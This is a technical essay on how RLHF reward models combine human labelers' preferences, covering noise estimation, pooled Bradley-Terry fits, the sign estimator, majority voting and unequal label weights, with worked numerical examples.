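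A developer can also correct for guessing by mixing in pairs where one response is gibberish. If labeler 1 picks the gibberish 10% of the time, they are probably guessing on 20% of pairs. Guessing adds 10 points to A's share, so subtracting them leaves 68, and dividing by the 80% of pairs they answer attentively gives back the original 85%. This correction requires no comparison between people's values beyond the assumption that nobody prefers gibberish. But it also assumes that labelers guess equally often on every kind of pair, which is doubtful if they skim long responses and read short ones.

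### Being easy to tell apart is not being important

Even perfectly attentive labelers can produce misleading logits. Whitfill and Slocum's comparison of a spelling mistake with dangerous medical advice concerned one developer's preferences. With several labelers, the same problem can determine whose view prevails.

Suppose A is a fluent answer that recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and B recommends the safe dose but misspells a common word. Labeler 1, who has no medical training, notices only the misspelling and picks A 99% of the time. Labeler 2 is a nurse who checks doses from memory and picks B 95% of the time. Labeler 1's fitted rewards favor A by 4.6 logits, and labeler 2's favor B by 2.9. Their sum favors the dangerous answer by 1.7 logits because the misspelling is easier to spot than the wrong dose.

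The problem remains even when both labelers understand everything, so choice noise can't be defended as the unit just by pointing out that labeler 1 is uninformed and would pick B after learning about the dose. One labeler might reject B 99% of the time because it mocks their religion, while another rejects A 99% of the time because it uses bullet points. The two fitted rewards would cancel exactly, though few people would think the two complaints deserve equal weight. More comparisons of the same kind would not change the result. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers directly how much an improvement is worth to them.

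### What noisy choices can mean

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) use labelers' errors to estimate the size of the reward gap between two responses. Their algorithm chooses which labeler to ask, and they find that a less reliable labeler is often more informative. However, the algorithm has to know each labeler's noise in advance. Otherwise, an occasional vote for the worse response might mean either that the gap is small or that the labeler was tired.

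There is also a limit to how much noise is useful. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that asks professors which kinds of paper a student should read. One professor is so precise that their answers reveal only how the kinds rank, and another is close to random. Benchmark papers are worth 5 to the student, and the system needs to know whether application papers are worth 8 or 6. The noisy professor would pick application papers over benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if they are worth 8 and 50.25% if they are worth 6, so telling the two cases apart takes tens of thousands of answers.

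How a developer should treat noise depends on where it comes from:

- **Inattention** says nothing about what a labeler values, so there is a good case for removing its effect.
- Limited expertise makes a labeler noisy on some prompts and precise on others. Liu and colleagues describe models in which a labeler's noise varies with the type of prompt or with the labeler's background. With a single noise level for all prompts, a nurse who is unsure about poetry would lose influence on medicine as well.
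- A hard pair makes everybody noisy, for instance when two long answers each contain a different mistake. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the noise vary from one judgment to the next according to how reliable each is likely to be, which amounts to giving the doubtful ones less weight.
- Real indifference is not noise at all. A careful labeler who picks A 55% of the time may hardly mind which response they get, and their small fitted reward is then correct.

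Repeating a question gives a better estimate of how often the labeler picks A, but that frequency is the same for a careless labeler with a strong preference and a careful one with a weak preference. Pairs with a gibberish response can expose inattention, but they can't show whether an attentive labeler finds the difference between two ordinary responses hard to see or unimportant.

### Estimating each labeler's noise

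Freedman and colleagues note that three influential projects on learning from human feedback assumed a single labeler with fixed noise, although people in those projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. They prove that a developer can estimate labelers' relative noise by asking them all about the same pair of responses. If all labelers share one reward function, labeler i picks the better response y over z with log-odds (r(y) − r(z))/s_i, where s_i is the labeler's noise level. The reward gap r(y) − r(z) is the same for everyone, so the ratio of two labelers' log-odds gives the inverse ratio of their noise levels. Someone who picks the better response 90% of the time (2.2 logits) is half as noisy as someone who picks it 75% of the time (1.1 logits). Finding the absolute noise levels requires knowing the reward gap.

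In a simulation with two labelers, one of them almost random, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061 on a scale whose top value is 1. Freedman and colleagues call this accurate, although the typical error is about 0.25. Their main case study replaces the labelers with COVID-19 tests. On their reliability scale, the inverse of noise, PCR tests score 2.54, antigen tests 1.32 and symptom surveys 0.36. A shared reward function makes sense here because all three tests detect the same infection.

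People with different values have no such common target. For labelers 1 and 2 in the distraction example, the log-odds of picking A are 1.73 and −1.39. If they had to share a reward function, the formula would give one of them a negative noise level, as if that labeler systematically preferred worse responses. Freedman and colleagues say they cover only people who share a utility function, and leave conflicts of value to social choice theory. The method is just as fragile when the labelers agree about which response is better, because the labeler who picks it 75% of the time may be as careful as the other but care half as much. Using a pair to measure two people's noise assumes that the pair matters equally to both, which is already an interpersonal comparison.

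Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use simulated robots and labelers to jointly estimate one reward for everybody and a trust value for each labeler. Trust multiplies the difference in reward inside the logistic function, so it plays the role of 1/s_i, except that it can also be negative. They prove that even when the labelers' comparisons overlap enough, the choices determine the rewards and trust values only up to a common scale and a shift of the rewards. They set the scale by giving the most trusted labeler a value of 1. The labelers' noise levels are then comparable only because the model assumes they all want the same things.

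Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, takes another route and estimates each labeler's scale from ratings between 0 and 100 rather than from errors.

### What the estimates do to influence

Suppose labeler 1 prefers A by 1 and has a noise level of 1, so they pick A 73% of the time. Labeler 2 prefers B by 1.5 but has a noise level of 2, so they pick B 68% of the time. Suppose the developer has also correctly estimated both noise levels from other pairs on which the labelers agree. The developer could use these estimates in several ways.

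| Method | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|
| Average the labelers' true rewards | −0.25 |
| Fit each labeler with unit noise, then average | +0.13 |
| Fit each labeler with unit noise, multiply by their noise, then average | −0.25 |
| Fit one shared reward, using each labeler's noise | +0.46 |

Using the labelers' known noise can move the result toward the true average or away from it. Multiplying each labeler's separately fitted rewards by their noise restores labeler 2's influence and recovers the true average. Including the noise in the fit of a single shared reward moves the result further from that average than ignoring the noise does. Labeler 2 loses influence in the shared fit both because their choices are closer to 50% and because the fit adjusts the reward less in response to each choice, since it treats those choices as less reliable. For small differences in reward,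 the interpersonal weights are about 1/s² in the shared fit, compared with 1/s when the developer fits each labeler separately, so a labeler who is twice as noisy counts about a quarter as much in the shared fit.

This is how statisticians combine several measurements of one quantity, and it is the right approach if A and B differ in whether they are correct. If they differ in tone, there is no single quantity to measure, and the shared fit gives labeler 1 more influence. Multiplying by the noise can instead give too much influence to labelers who seem noisy. It wrongly doubles labeler 2's influence if they are a careful person with mild preferences, and it gives a labeler who answers almost at random an enormous multiplier based on a poor estimate.

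Hosseini and colleagues discount noisy labelers even more steeply, since they also weight each labeler's part of the loss by the size of that labeler's trust value. By the same small-difference approximation, a labeler with half the trust would count an eighth as much. Their method also reverses the choices of a consistent dissenter. With three reliable simulated labelers and one who always preferred the worse behavior, it found the correct reward in all 200 runs and gave the dissenter a trust value of about −0.84. With one reliable labeler and three dissenters, it found the reversed reward in every run, because it treats the larger side as reliable.

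For a robot learning to open a door, that is sensible as long as most labelers are right. But if three labelers share labeler 1's taste and one shares labeler 2's, the lone labeler's votes for B could become evidence for A, and that labeler would be better off not voting. Partial dissent also reduces influence. A simulated labeler who randomly reversed their choices a quarter or half of the time ended up with trust near zero or slightly above it.

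Hosseini and colleagues describe related methods for language models, though they do not claim that their own method suits disagreements about values. One of the related methods, RGPO, estimates a consensus from inconsistent feedback and scales its training updates by how reliably labelers agree with that consensus. Halpern and colleagues observe that ordinary reward modeling already treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one truth. Estimating reliability from agreement also lowers the influence of the people who differ most.

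Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated noise could track seniority, education or cultural background, so that a system would rarely consult certain groups. They suggest auditing the estimates for such patterns and setting fairness rules for whom the system asks. Pairs in which one response is gibberish would help with this audit. If a group spots the gibberish as often as everyone else but gets low reliability scores on ordinary pairs, inattention is unlikely to explain the low scores.

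## One reward model trained on everyone's labels: how much each person counts

Estimating a separate reward for each labeler takes many comparisons from every one of them, so developers usually pool all the comparisons, without recording who made which, and fit a single Bradley-Terry reward. This procedure implicitly weighs labelers against one another, even though it never adds up their rewards. When labelers disagree, the fitted reward is a compromise between theirs, and how close it is to each labeler's reward depends on how strongly that labeler's choices affect the fit.

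### Seventy percent against thirty

Aouad and colleagues give an example in which this pooled reward model ranks two responses differently from the utilitarian sum. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer response A to response B by 1 logit, and the other 30% prefer B by 3 logits. Perhaps A contains a joke about disabled people that most labelers find slightly amusing and a minority finds hurtful. The average reward of A minus that of B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the sum favors B, while the pooled model favors A.

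A labeler from the majority picks A 73.1% of the time, and one from the minority picks it 4.7% of the time. If everyone labels equally often, A wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6% of the comparisons. The pooled model's rewards depend only on this figure, so it scores A above B by log(52.6/47.4), about 0.10 logits. If the base model gives A and B equal probability and λ is 20, the trained model produces A 89% of the time. A model trained on the average reward would produce it 2% of the time.

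Making the minority's preference stronger hardly helps them.

| How strongly 30% prefer B | Average reward, A minus B | Comparisons A wins | Pooled reward, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | +0.4 | 59.2% | +0.37 |
| 3 logits | −0.2 | 52.6% | +0.10 |
| 10 logits | −2.3 | 51.2% | +0.05 |
| 100 logits | −29.3 | 51.2% | +0.05 |

If a minority labeler already picks B over A 95% of the time, that rate can rise only to 100%, however much more they come to dislike A. As their dislike grows, the average loss from choosing A grows without limit, but the pooled model still chooses A.

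### What pooled choices cannot reveal

Now take a second population, in which every labeler prefers A by 0.10 logits. These labelers also pick A 52.6% of the time. The sum is higher for B in the first population and for A in the second, but the pooled data are the same, so no analysis of them can show which response has the higher sum. Adding more responses doesn't necessarily help. If everyone considers C and D exactly as good as B, the two populations still produce identical frequencies on every pair.

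The problem arises because the logistic function is curved. Suppose that labelers instead picked A with probability ½ + d/10, where d is their reward for A minus their reward for B. The majority would pick A 60% of the time and the minority 20%, which makes 48% overall. Since 48% is ½ − 0.2/10, a developer could calculate the average reward difference of −0.2 from it. With a linear function like this, averaging people's probabilities is equivalent to averaging their rewards. The logistic function flattens out, so a labeler's first logit of preference changes their probability of picking an option by 23 percentage points, while their third changes it by only 7. But a linear function can't serve as a general model of choice, because it predicts probabilities below 0 or above 1 when reward differences are large enough.

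Several papers reach the same conclusion in more general settings. Farias (2026), in *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity*, notes that recovering the average reward from pooled comparisons is provably impossible in the worst case. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, also find that binary choices from anonymous labelers don't determine the average, and they recover it by adding response time as a second signal. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, the best single policy for a divided population maximizes the average reward across types of user, but training it requires extra information about the labelers. Even a little information improves the result, and feedback from every type on every comparison is enough to learn the best policy.

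The impossibility has an exception, which Aouad and colleagues take from a 2012 result by the economist Jeremy Fox and others. Pooled choices determine the average if rewards are weighted sums of features and the compared responses can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. The logistic function is almost a straight line with slope ¼ near zero, so when reward differences are small, the pooled frequency is close to ½ plus a quarter of the average reward difference.

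Suppose a pair of responses differs in the same way as A and B but only a tenth as much. The majority prefers the first by 0.1 and the minority prefers the second by 0.3. The first response wins 49.5% of the comparisons, so the pooled frequency now favors the second, as the sum does. However, telling 49.5% from 50% takes around 40,000 labels on such pairs, and a developer would have to produce responses that are a tenth as offensive to exactly the same people.

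Recovering the average is also easier than learning what the different groups want. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2024) finds that even in a simple linear model, one binary comparison per person is not enough to identify the preferences of hidden groups. According to its subtitle, ternary preferences are needed instead.

### How hard each labeler pulls

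Aouad and colleagues also work out what the pooled model does recover when rewards are linear. Let x be the list of differences between two responses' features, b_i the list of weights that labeler i puts on those features, and b the weights that the pooled model learns. Labeler i picks the first response with probability σ(x·b_i), where x·b_i is the sum of the feature differences times the weights. Write p(x) for the average of these probabilities over all labelers. If b changes slightly, the expected logistic loss on this pair changes at the rate

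(σ(x·b) − p(x)) x.

At the best fit these rates average to zero over all pairs, which gives

average over pairs of σ(x·b) x = average over pairs and labelers of σ(x·b_i) x.

Each labeler therefore influences the model through their own term, the average of σ(x·b_i) x over the pairs.

To evaluate it, Aouad and colleagues assume that feature differences follow a normal distribution and apply Stein's lemma. The lemma holds that if x is a standard normal variable, the average of x f(x) equals the average of the derivative f′(x). (It follows from integrating by parts, because the slope of the normal density at x is −x times the density.) With one feature, f(x) is σ(x b_i), and its derivative is b_i σ′(x b_i). The labeler's pull is then

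b_i × w(b_i), where w(b_i) is the average of σ′(x b_i) over pairs.

The same formula holds for several features. The left-hand side of the equation is b times a positive number, so the pooled weights b point in the direction of the average of w(b_i) b_i. The utilitarian sum uses the unweighted average of the b_i.

The derivative σ′(t) equals σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is the variance of a single choice. It is 0.25 for a labeler who is equally likely to pick either response and 0.007 for one who picks the same response 99.3% of the time, so the interpersonal weight w shrinks as people become more decisive. To see how this affects a labeler's influence, consider one feature, such as how formal a response is, whose differences between responses have a standard deviation of 1. When two responses differ by one unit, a labeler of strength 1 picks the more formal one 73% of the time.

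| Labeler's strength | Weight | Pull (weight × strength) | Pull relative to strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.40 | 1.9 |

As b_i grows, a labeler's weight falls in proportion to 1/b_i, so their pull, which is the weight times b_i, levels off above zero. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Aouad and colleagues state that the pull of very decisive people falls to zero, so that the pooled model ignores them, but only the weight falls to zero. The limit of the pull can be found without the lemma. A completely decisive labeler picks the more formal response every time, so σ(x b_i) is 1 when x is positive and 0 when it is negative. Their pull is then the average of x over the normal distribution, with negative values counted as zero, which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

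The two-response example in the paper's appendix agrees with this limit. If the minority's preference is extremely strong and the majority's is 1 logit, the pooled model sides with the majority only when the majority makes up more than about 68% of the population. It would therefore side with a minority of 35%, which could not happen if it ignored the minority. In the lay summary of the later conference version, Aouad and colleagues make only the milder claim that the standard method can give too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones. The calculation supports that claim.

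The ceiling exists because a label records which response someone prefers, not how strongly. Two labelers who differ only in strength, one at 5 and the other at 50, pick the same response on almost every pair, so they supply almost the same data. The ceiling doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Developers show the two responses in random order, so subtracting ½ from every probability leaves the equation for b unchanged. Each labeler then contributes σ(x·b_i) − ½ times the feature difference, which is at most half that difference in size.

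When preferences are mild, the weights are all close to ¼, and the pooled model is close to the average of the rewards a developer would get by fitting each labeler separately. When preferences are strong, it is closer to a headcount. A developer might defend the headcount because it prevents anyone from gaining unlimited influence by holding an extreme view, just as a ballot doesn't record how badly a voter wants a candidate to win. That is a respectable argument for voting, but it doesn't support the claim that the pooled reward measures average welfare. The model also switches between the two principles according to how predictable people's choices are, and few people would choose that as a rule for when to count votes and when to average rewards.

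### Disagreement over two features

Differences between labelers' weights can also change what the model learns to value. Aouad and colleagues construct a case with two features, which we can call accuracy and brevity. Half the labelers put a weight of 2 on accuracy and −1 on brevity, because short answers leave out things they want to know. The other half put 0 on accuracy and 1 on brevity. The average weights are 1 on accuracy and 0 on brevity.

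The first group has stronger preferences, so its weight w is lower, 0.14 against 0.21. The pooled model's coefficients are about 0.62 on accuracy and 0.14 on brevity, so it rewards short answers even though the population as a whole is indifferent to length.

The reward for accuracy is also lower than the average of 1, because opposing choices bring the pooled frequencies closer to 50%. On prompts where people agree, the fitted rewards differ more and the trained policy shifts further from the base model. Raising λ to compensate would make the policy shift even further on those prompts too.

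These weights apply to rewards that are linear in the features. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each response can instead have its own reward, independent of the others, the pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn labeler prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. The ranking therefore favors broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate, and it can change if the developer draws the rivals differently.

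Sometimes no reward fits the pooled choices. Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Three equally large groups of very decisive labelers would produce this pattern if they ranked the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B.

Matching each of the three results would take a reward difference of log 2, about 0.69, but the differences around the cycle must add up to zero, so no rewards can match all three. If the developer samples all pairs equally, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward, and training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the base model. The utilitarian sum can still favor one response. If the first group cares far more about its ranking than the other two groups care about theirs, the sum favors A, but the pooled data would be the same whichever group cared most.

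### The sign estimator

Since the size of the pooled reward is unreliable, Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which uses only which response in each pair wins more than half of the comparisons. The logistic loss penalizes a confident mistake more than a slight one, whereas the sign estimator penalizes every mistake equally. It therefore chooses the reward whose ranking agrees with the most recorded choices. Farias describes it as repurposing the maximum score estimator, which the economist Charles Manski devised in the 1970s to study choices without assuming a particular distribution of noise.

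The method recovers the ranking by average reward if people's disagreements are symmetric. For any two responses, let t be the difference in reward between them, averaged over labelers. Each labeler's difference is t plus a personal deviation. Symmetry means that for every labeler who deviates by some amount in one direction, another deviates by the same amount in the other.

If t is zero, a labeler with deviation e picks the first response with probability σ(e), and their counterpart with deviation −e picks it with probability σ(−e) = 1 − σ(e). Each pair averages exactly 50%, so the whole population does too. If t rises above zero, every labeler becomes more likely to pick the first response, so the pooled frequency rises above 50%. If t is negative, the frequency falls below 50%. The response that wins more than half the comparisons is therefore the one with the higher average reward.

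In the accuracy and brevity example, the two groups deviate from the average by equal and opposite amounts, so their views on brevity cancel out. For any pair of responses, more than half of the pooled labels favor the first exactly when it is more accurate. The sign estimator therefore rewards accuracy and ignores brevity, as the average does.

The 70/30 population violates the assumption because deviations from the average difference of −0.2 are not symmetric. The majority deviates by +1.2 and the minority by −2.8. The sign estimator was designed to recover the average, and this population is the example used to motivate it, but A wins 52.6% of the comparisons, so the estimator also ranks A first even though B has the higher average utility.

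Aouad and colleagues call symmetry a mild assumption and note that it covers the standard economic model of consumers with different tastes, in which each person's weights come from a normal distribution. But under symmetry the median labeler's preference equals the average preference, so the majority and the utilitarian sum can never favor opposite options. People worry about majorities when a small group has much more at stake than everyone else. Those cases are asymmetric by definition, and the pooled data on a pair can't reveal them.

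Counting mistakes makes the reward model hard to train. A small change in the reward usually changes no ranking, so the count stays the same and the usual training methods have no slope to follow. Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth S-shaped curve and sharpen it as training goes on. A convex loss such as the logistic would be easier to optimize but would bring back the original bias. Their method also learns slowly, because its error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data. This is still much better than earlier methods of similar generality, whose bounds get worse as the number of features grows.

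A developer also needs more than a ranking, because the trained policy depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. This matters little with linear rewards, because the sign estimator recovers the feature weights up to a common multiple, which adjusting λ can compensate for. For other rewards, Aouad and colleagues show that the ranking determines the policy only if the model always produces its top-ranked response, and they offer weaker guarantees otherwise. Farias connects the method to Nash learning, which skips the reward and looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy's.

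### A test on digital twins

Nobody knows the true average reward of real labelers, so Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated ones. They took 200 "digital twins" from a collection of more than 2,000, each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. In earlier work, language models that had read some of a person's answers predicted the rest with about 88% accuracy. For 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each twin and asked for the probability that this person would prefer the first response.

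They fitted a reward for each twin from these probabilities, as a weighted sum of 2,880 features that another language model extracted from the text. They treated the average of the 200 sets of weights as the truth. They then generated choices from the fitted rewards, pooled them, and compared what the two methods recovered.

With 200,000 comparisons, the weights from the standard pooled fit pointed 63° away from the true average, and those from the sign estimator pointed 41° away, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The learned reward disagreed with the average on 11.6% of pairs with the pooled fit and 8.2% with the sign estimator. These figures, from the appendix, give a 29% reduction in disagreement, which is smaller than the 40% in the main text.

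An angle of 41° is still large. If feature differences pointed equally often in every direction, the estimate would disagree with the truth on 23% of pairs. It disagrees on only 8%, which suggests that real responses differ mostly along features on which the estimate is good.

The researchers also exaggerated the disagreement between twins by raising the variance of their weights twelvefold. The standard fit's disagreement with the average rose to 18.2% and the sign estimator's to 11.2%. A third method, which sorts labelers into groups and fits a reward to each group, did better than the standard fit with two groups and worse with three or five. It never did better than the sign estimator, even though it used information about which labeler made each comparison.

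The twins did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, and the researchers take the result as evidence that the method tolerates departures from it. But the twins are an easy test, because their probabilities of preferring a response differed by only 10 percentage points on average, and all of them came from one language model playing 200 people. The experiment included nothing like a minority that is badly hurt by something the majority mildly enjoys.

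According to the lay summary of the later version, the sign estimator also predicts preferences better than the standard method on real human feedback. This result is good evidence that the estimator captures which responses most people choose, but it can't show that those responses have the highest average reward, because nobody has measured average reward on real data.

### The unit that remains

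Both the standard fit and the sign estimator treat a logit as worth the same to everybody, and whether the symmetry assumption holds also depends on this choice of unit. Suppose three equal-sized groups value A over B by −1, 0.5 and 2 logits. These values deviate from their average of 0.5 by −1.5, 0 and 1.5, so they are symmetric. A wins 59% of the comparisons, and the sign estimator correctly gives A the higher average.

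Now suppose that the first group's choices are three times as noisy as the others', perhaps because its members label in a second language. On a scale that gives everyone the same unit, this group prefers B by 3, and the three values are −3, 0.5 and 2. The average is −0.17, so B should win, and the population is no longer symmetric. Every labeler's choice probabilities are unchanged, so A still wins 59% of the comparisons and the sign estimator still ranks it first. A developer can't correct for the noise afterwards, because the pooled dataset doesn't record who made each choice.

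## Unequal numbers of labels and unequal training weights

A labeler's influence over a pooled reward model depends on how many comparisons they answer as well as how decisive they are. The loss sums over labels, not people, so a person who answers 2,000 comparisons has 100 times the weight of an equally decisive person who answers 20.

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 1 logit, and the other 40% prefer B by 1 logit. The first group picks A 73.1% of the time, and the second group picks A 26.9% of the time. If everyone labels equally often, A wins 0.6 × 73.1% + 0.4 × 26.9% = 54.6% of the comparisons. If the second group supplies 55% of the labels, A wins 0.45 × 73.1% + 0.55 × 26.9% = 47.7%, so B ranks first. The last column shows how often the trained model produces A if the base model is equally likely to produce either response.

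| Second group's share of labels | Labels per member, second group to first | Comparisons A wins | Pooled reward, A minus B | Share of A at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 to 1 | 54.6% | +0.19 | 98% |
| 50% | 1.5 to 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 1.8 to 1 | 47.7% | −0.09 | 14% |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row, and the average reward favors A by 0.2 in all of them. If the dataset records who made each comparison, a developer can recover the first row's result by dividing each label's weight by the number of labels that person supplied. This makes the estimate less precise, because a few answers from an occasional labeler then count as much as hundreds from a regular one.

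### How many labels each person supplies

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data when the researchers checked. The researchers read those workers' conversations and kept working with the people who wrote varied and sophisticated ones. None of the 28 selected workers in the paper's demographic table was 55 or older, compared with 18 of the 115 general workers.

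If another 100 people had supplied the remaining 20%, each of the 20 regulars would have had 20 times the weight of each of those 100. Thirteen regulars who agreed could have outvoted the other 107 people. Giving each person the same total weight would have left 10,000 such labels about as informative as 2,850 equally weighted labels.

Pay and filtering also affect how many labels each person contributes. Bai and colleagues found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where payment is usually per task, produced labels much faster than workers on Upwork, where hourly pay is easier to arrange. They also dropped every comparison in which the labeler chose the weakest available strength of preference, and weighted the rest equally. A labeler who is often nearly indifferent therefore contributes fewer labels to training.

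*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 830 per contractor. Usually only one contractor labeled each comparison, although contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Each contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The loss divides by the number of pairs, so each ranking has the same total weight regardless of its length. Without that division, someone who ranked nine responses would have six times the weight of someone who ranked four.

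Ouyang and colleagues capped the prompts they took from any one customer at 200, and a developer could cap labels per labeler in the same way. They also say that when text mainly affects a minority group, they might want labelers from that group to count more.

Newer collections involve many more people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people and linked each person's feedback to a survey of their background. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the participants came from 75 countries, but 600 of them were in two samples of 300 matched to the British and American censuses, so two countries with about 5% of the world's population supplied 40% of the participants. Each turn after the first adds a pair of rated responses, so participants who have longer conversations also supply more comparisons.

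The Community Alignment dataset contains over 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people in five countries. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyzed only the 2,387 people who made at least 20 comparisons, so at least a fifth of the labelers had no weight in the analysis.

### Majority labels before training

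Some datasets contain several people's judgments of the same pair, and developers usually train only on the majority's choice. Suppose 70% of labelers always pick A and 30% always pick B. With three labelers per pair, A gets the majority with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%.

| Labelers per pair | Training labels that favor A | Pooled reward, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 78% | 1.29 |
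| 5 | 84% | 1.64 |
| Very many | 100% | No limit |

The more labelers a developer hires for each pair, the less influence the minority has. People who are in the minority on some pairs regain some influence on the pairs where they are in the majority, but people who are outnumbered on every prompt, such as those who always want plainer language, do not.

Majority labels can also reverse what the model rewards. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer the shorter response on two thirds of the prompts, and 95% prefer the longer one on the rest. The shorter response wins 48% of the individual labels. If each label is instead the majority vote of three labelers, the shorter response wins 53%, so a reward model that treats length the same way on every prompt learns to favor short responses. A party can win an election in a similar way by winning many districts narrowly and losing a few by a wide margin.

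Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that had previously offered only combined labels: MultiPref, with four labelers per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. After excluding pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found that labelers disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 had dropped the pairs with the most disagreement. When the researchers examined samples of the contested pairs, they traced most disagreements to taste or ambiguous prompts rather than mistakes.

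They then trained reward models on majority labels and on all labels. On MultiPref pairs that most labelers considered a tie, the majority-trained Bradley-Terry model gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 58% for the model trained on all labels. Training on majority labels thus made the model overconfident even where people were indifferent. Using all the labels did not solve the problem, because both models still treated contested pairs much like pairs on which people agreed.

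### What a little more weight does to welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues work out how people's welfare changes when one labeler's answers to one pair get slightly more weight in training. They assume, as in the earlier analysis of pooled training, that rewards are weighted sums of features. Let x again be the list of feature differences between two responses, b_i labeler i's weights, and b the pooled model's weights. The deployed model picks the first response with probability σ(x·b), and person i's welfare is

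U_i = average over pairs of (x·b_i) × (σ(x·b) − ½).

This is what the person gains compared with a coin flip between the two responses. Since b_i is the same for every pair, it can come out of the average, which gives U_i = b_i·ψ, where ψ is the average of x(σ(x·b) − ½) over pairs. ψ is called the model's impact. It has one number per feature, and together with b_i those numbers determine each person's welfare.

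If the training pairs resemble the pairs the model is used on, everyone gets the same welfare from the pooled model as they would from a lottery that draws one labeler for each pair and follows that labeler's choice. Each person's chance of being drawn is their share of the labels on that pair. At the proportions that Bai and colleagues found, someone from a group of about 20 people would decide four answers in five.

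To measure the effect of extra weight, the researchers use the influence function, a statistical tool for working out how an estimate responds to a little more weight on one observation. Extra weight on labeler i's answers moves b in proportion to σ(x·b_i) − σ(x·b), the gap between how often the labeler and the model pick the first response. It moves b less if the other labels already pin it down firmly. The change in b then alters the model's choices on every pair, and with them everyone's welfare. Together these steps give

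effect on average welfare = (σ(x·b_i) − σ(x·b)) × (x·η),

where η is a list of feature weights that is the same for every label. If the pairs in training and in use have the same distribution, η reduces to the average of all the b_i, and x·η is the average person's reward difference. Extra weight on a label then raises welfare if the labeler leans further than the model does towards the response with the higher average reward.

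In the opening example, when the second group supplies 55% of the labels, the model picks A 47.7% of the time, and the average reward favors A by 0.2. A label from the first group has an effect of (0.731 − 0.477) × 0.2 = +0.051, and one from the second has an effect of (0.269 − 0.477) × 0.2 = −0.042. Weighted by the groups' shares of the labels, these effects cancel, because 0.45 × 0.051 ≈ 0.55 × 0.042.

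The effects cancel because, as in the earlier derivation, the gaps between labelers and model, each multiplied by its x, average to zero at the best fit. Since η is the same for every label, the welfare effects also average to zero. This happens with any division of the labels. If the groups supply 60% and 40%, the effects are +0.037 and −0.055, which cancel when weighted by those shares. The zero average is therefore no evidence that the label shares are good.

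If a developer instead chooses the training weights to maximize average welfare, the effect of every label still in use must be zero. Otherwise, the developer could raise average welfare by giving more weight to a label with a positive effect or less weight to one with a negative effect.

In the example, the best weighting counts only the first group's labels. The model then picks A 73% of the time, as often as that group does, and the remaining effects are zero because the other 40% of people have lost all their influence. A developer who aims for fair representation would have to reject this weighting.

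Weights can also serve the more modest aim of making the pooled reward equal the average reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is possible if the developer can set each labeler's weight on each pair. In the earlier example, where 70% prefer A by 1 logit and 30% prefer B by 3, the minority's labels would need 41% of the weight, about 1.6 times as much per person as the majority's. But the developer must already know each group's reward to calculate that figure, and could then average the rewards directly.

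### Who gains and who loses

The model with the highest average welfare always produces the response with the higher average reward. If its impact is ψ*, person i loses b_i·(ψ* − ψ) when the developer deploys the pooled model instead. When the second group provides 55% of the labels, each member of the first group loses 0.52 and each member of the second gains 0.52, so the average loss is 0.10.

The researchers also calculate one labeler's effect on each of the others by comparing the model with one trained without that labeler.

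A developer can protect people by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the best model that meets this minimum still maximizes a weighted sum of rewards, with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below it. If nobody in the example may do worse than under a coin flip, the second group's total weight must rise from 0.4 to 0.6 to match the first group's. The model then picks A half the time, so nobody does better than under the coin flip.

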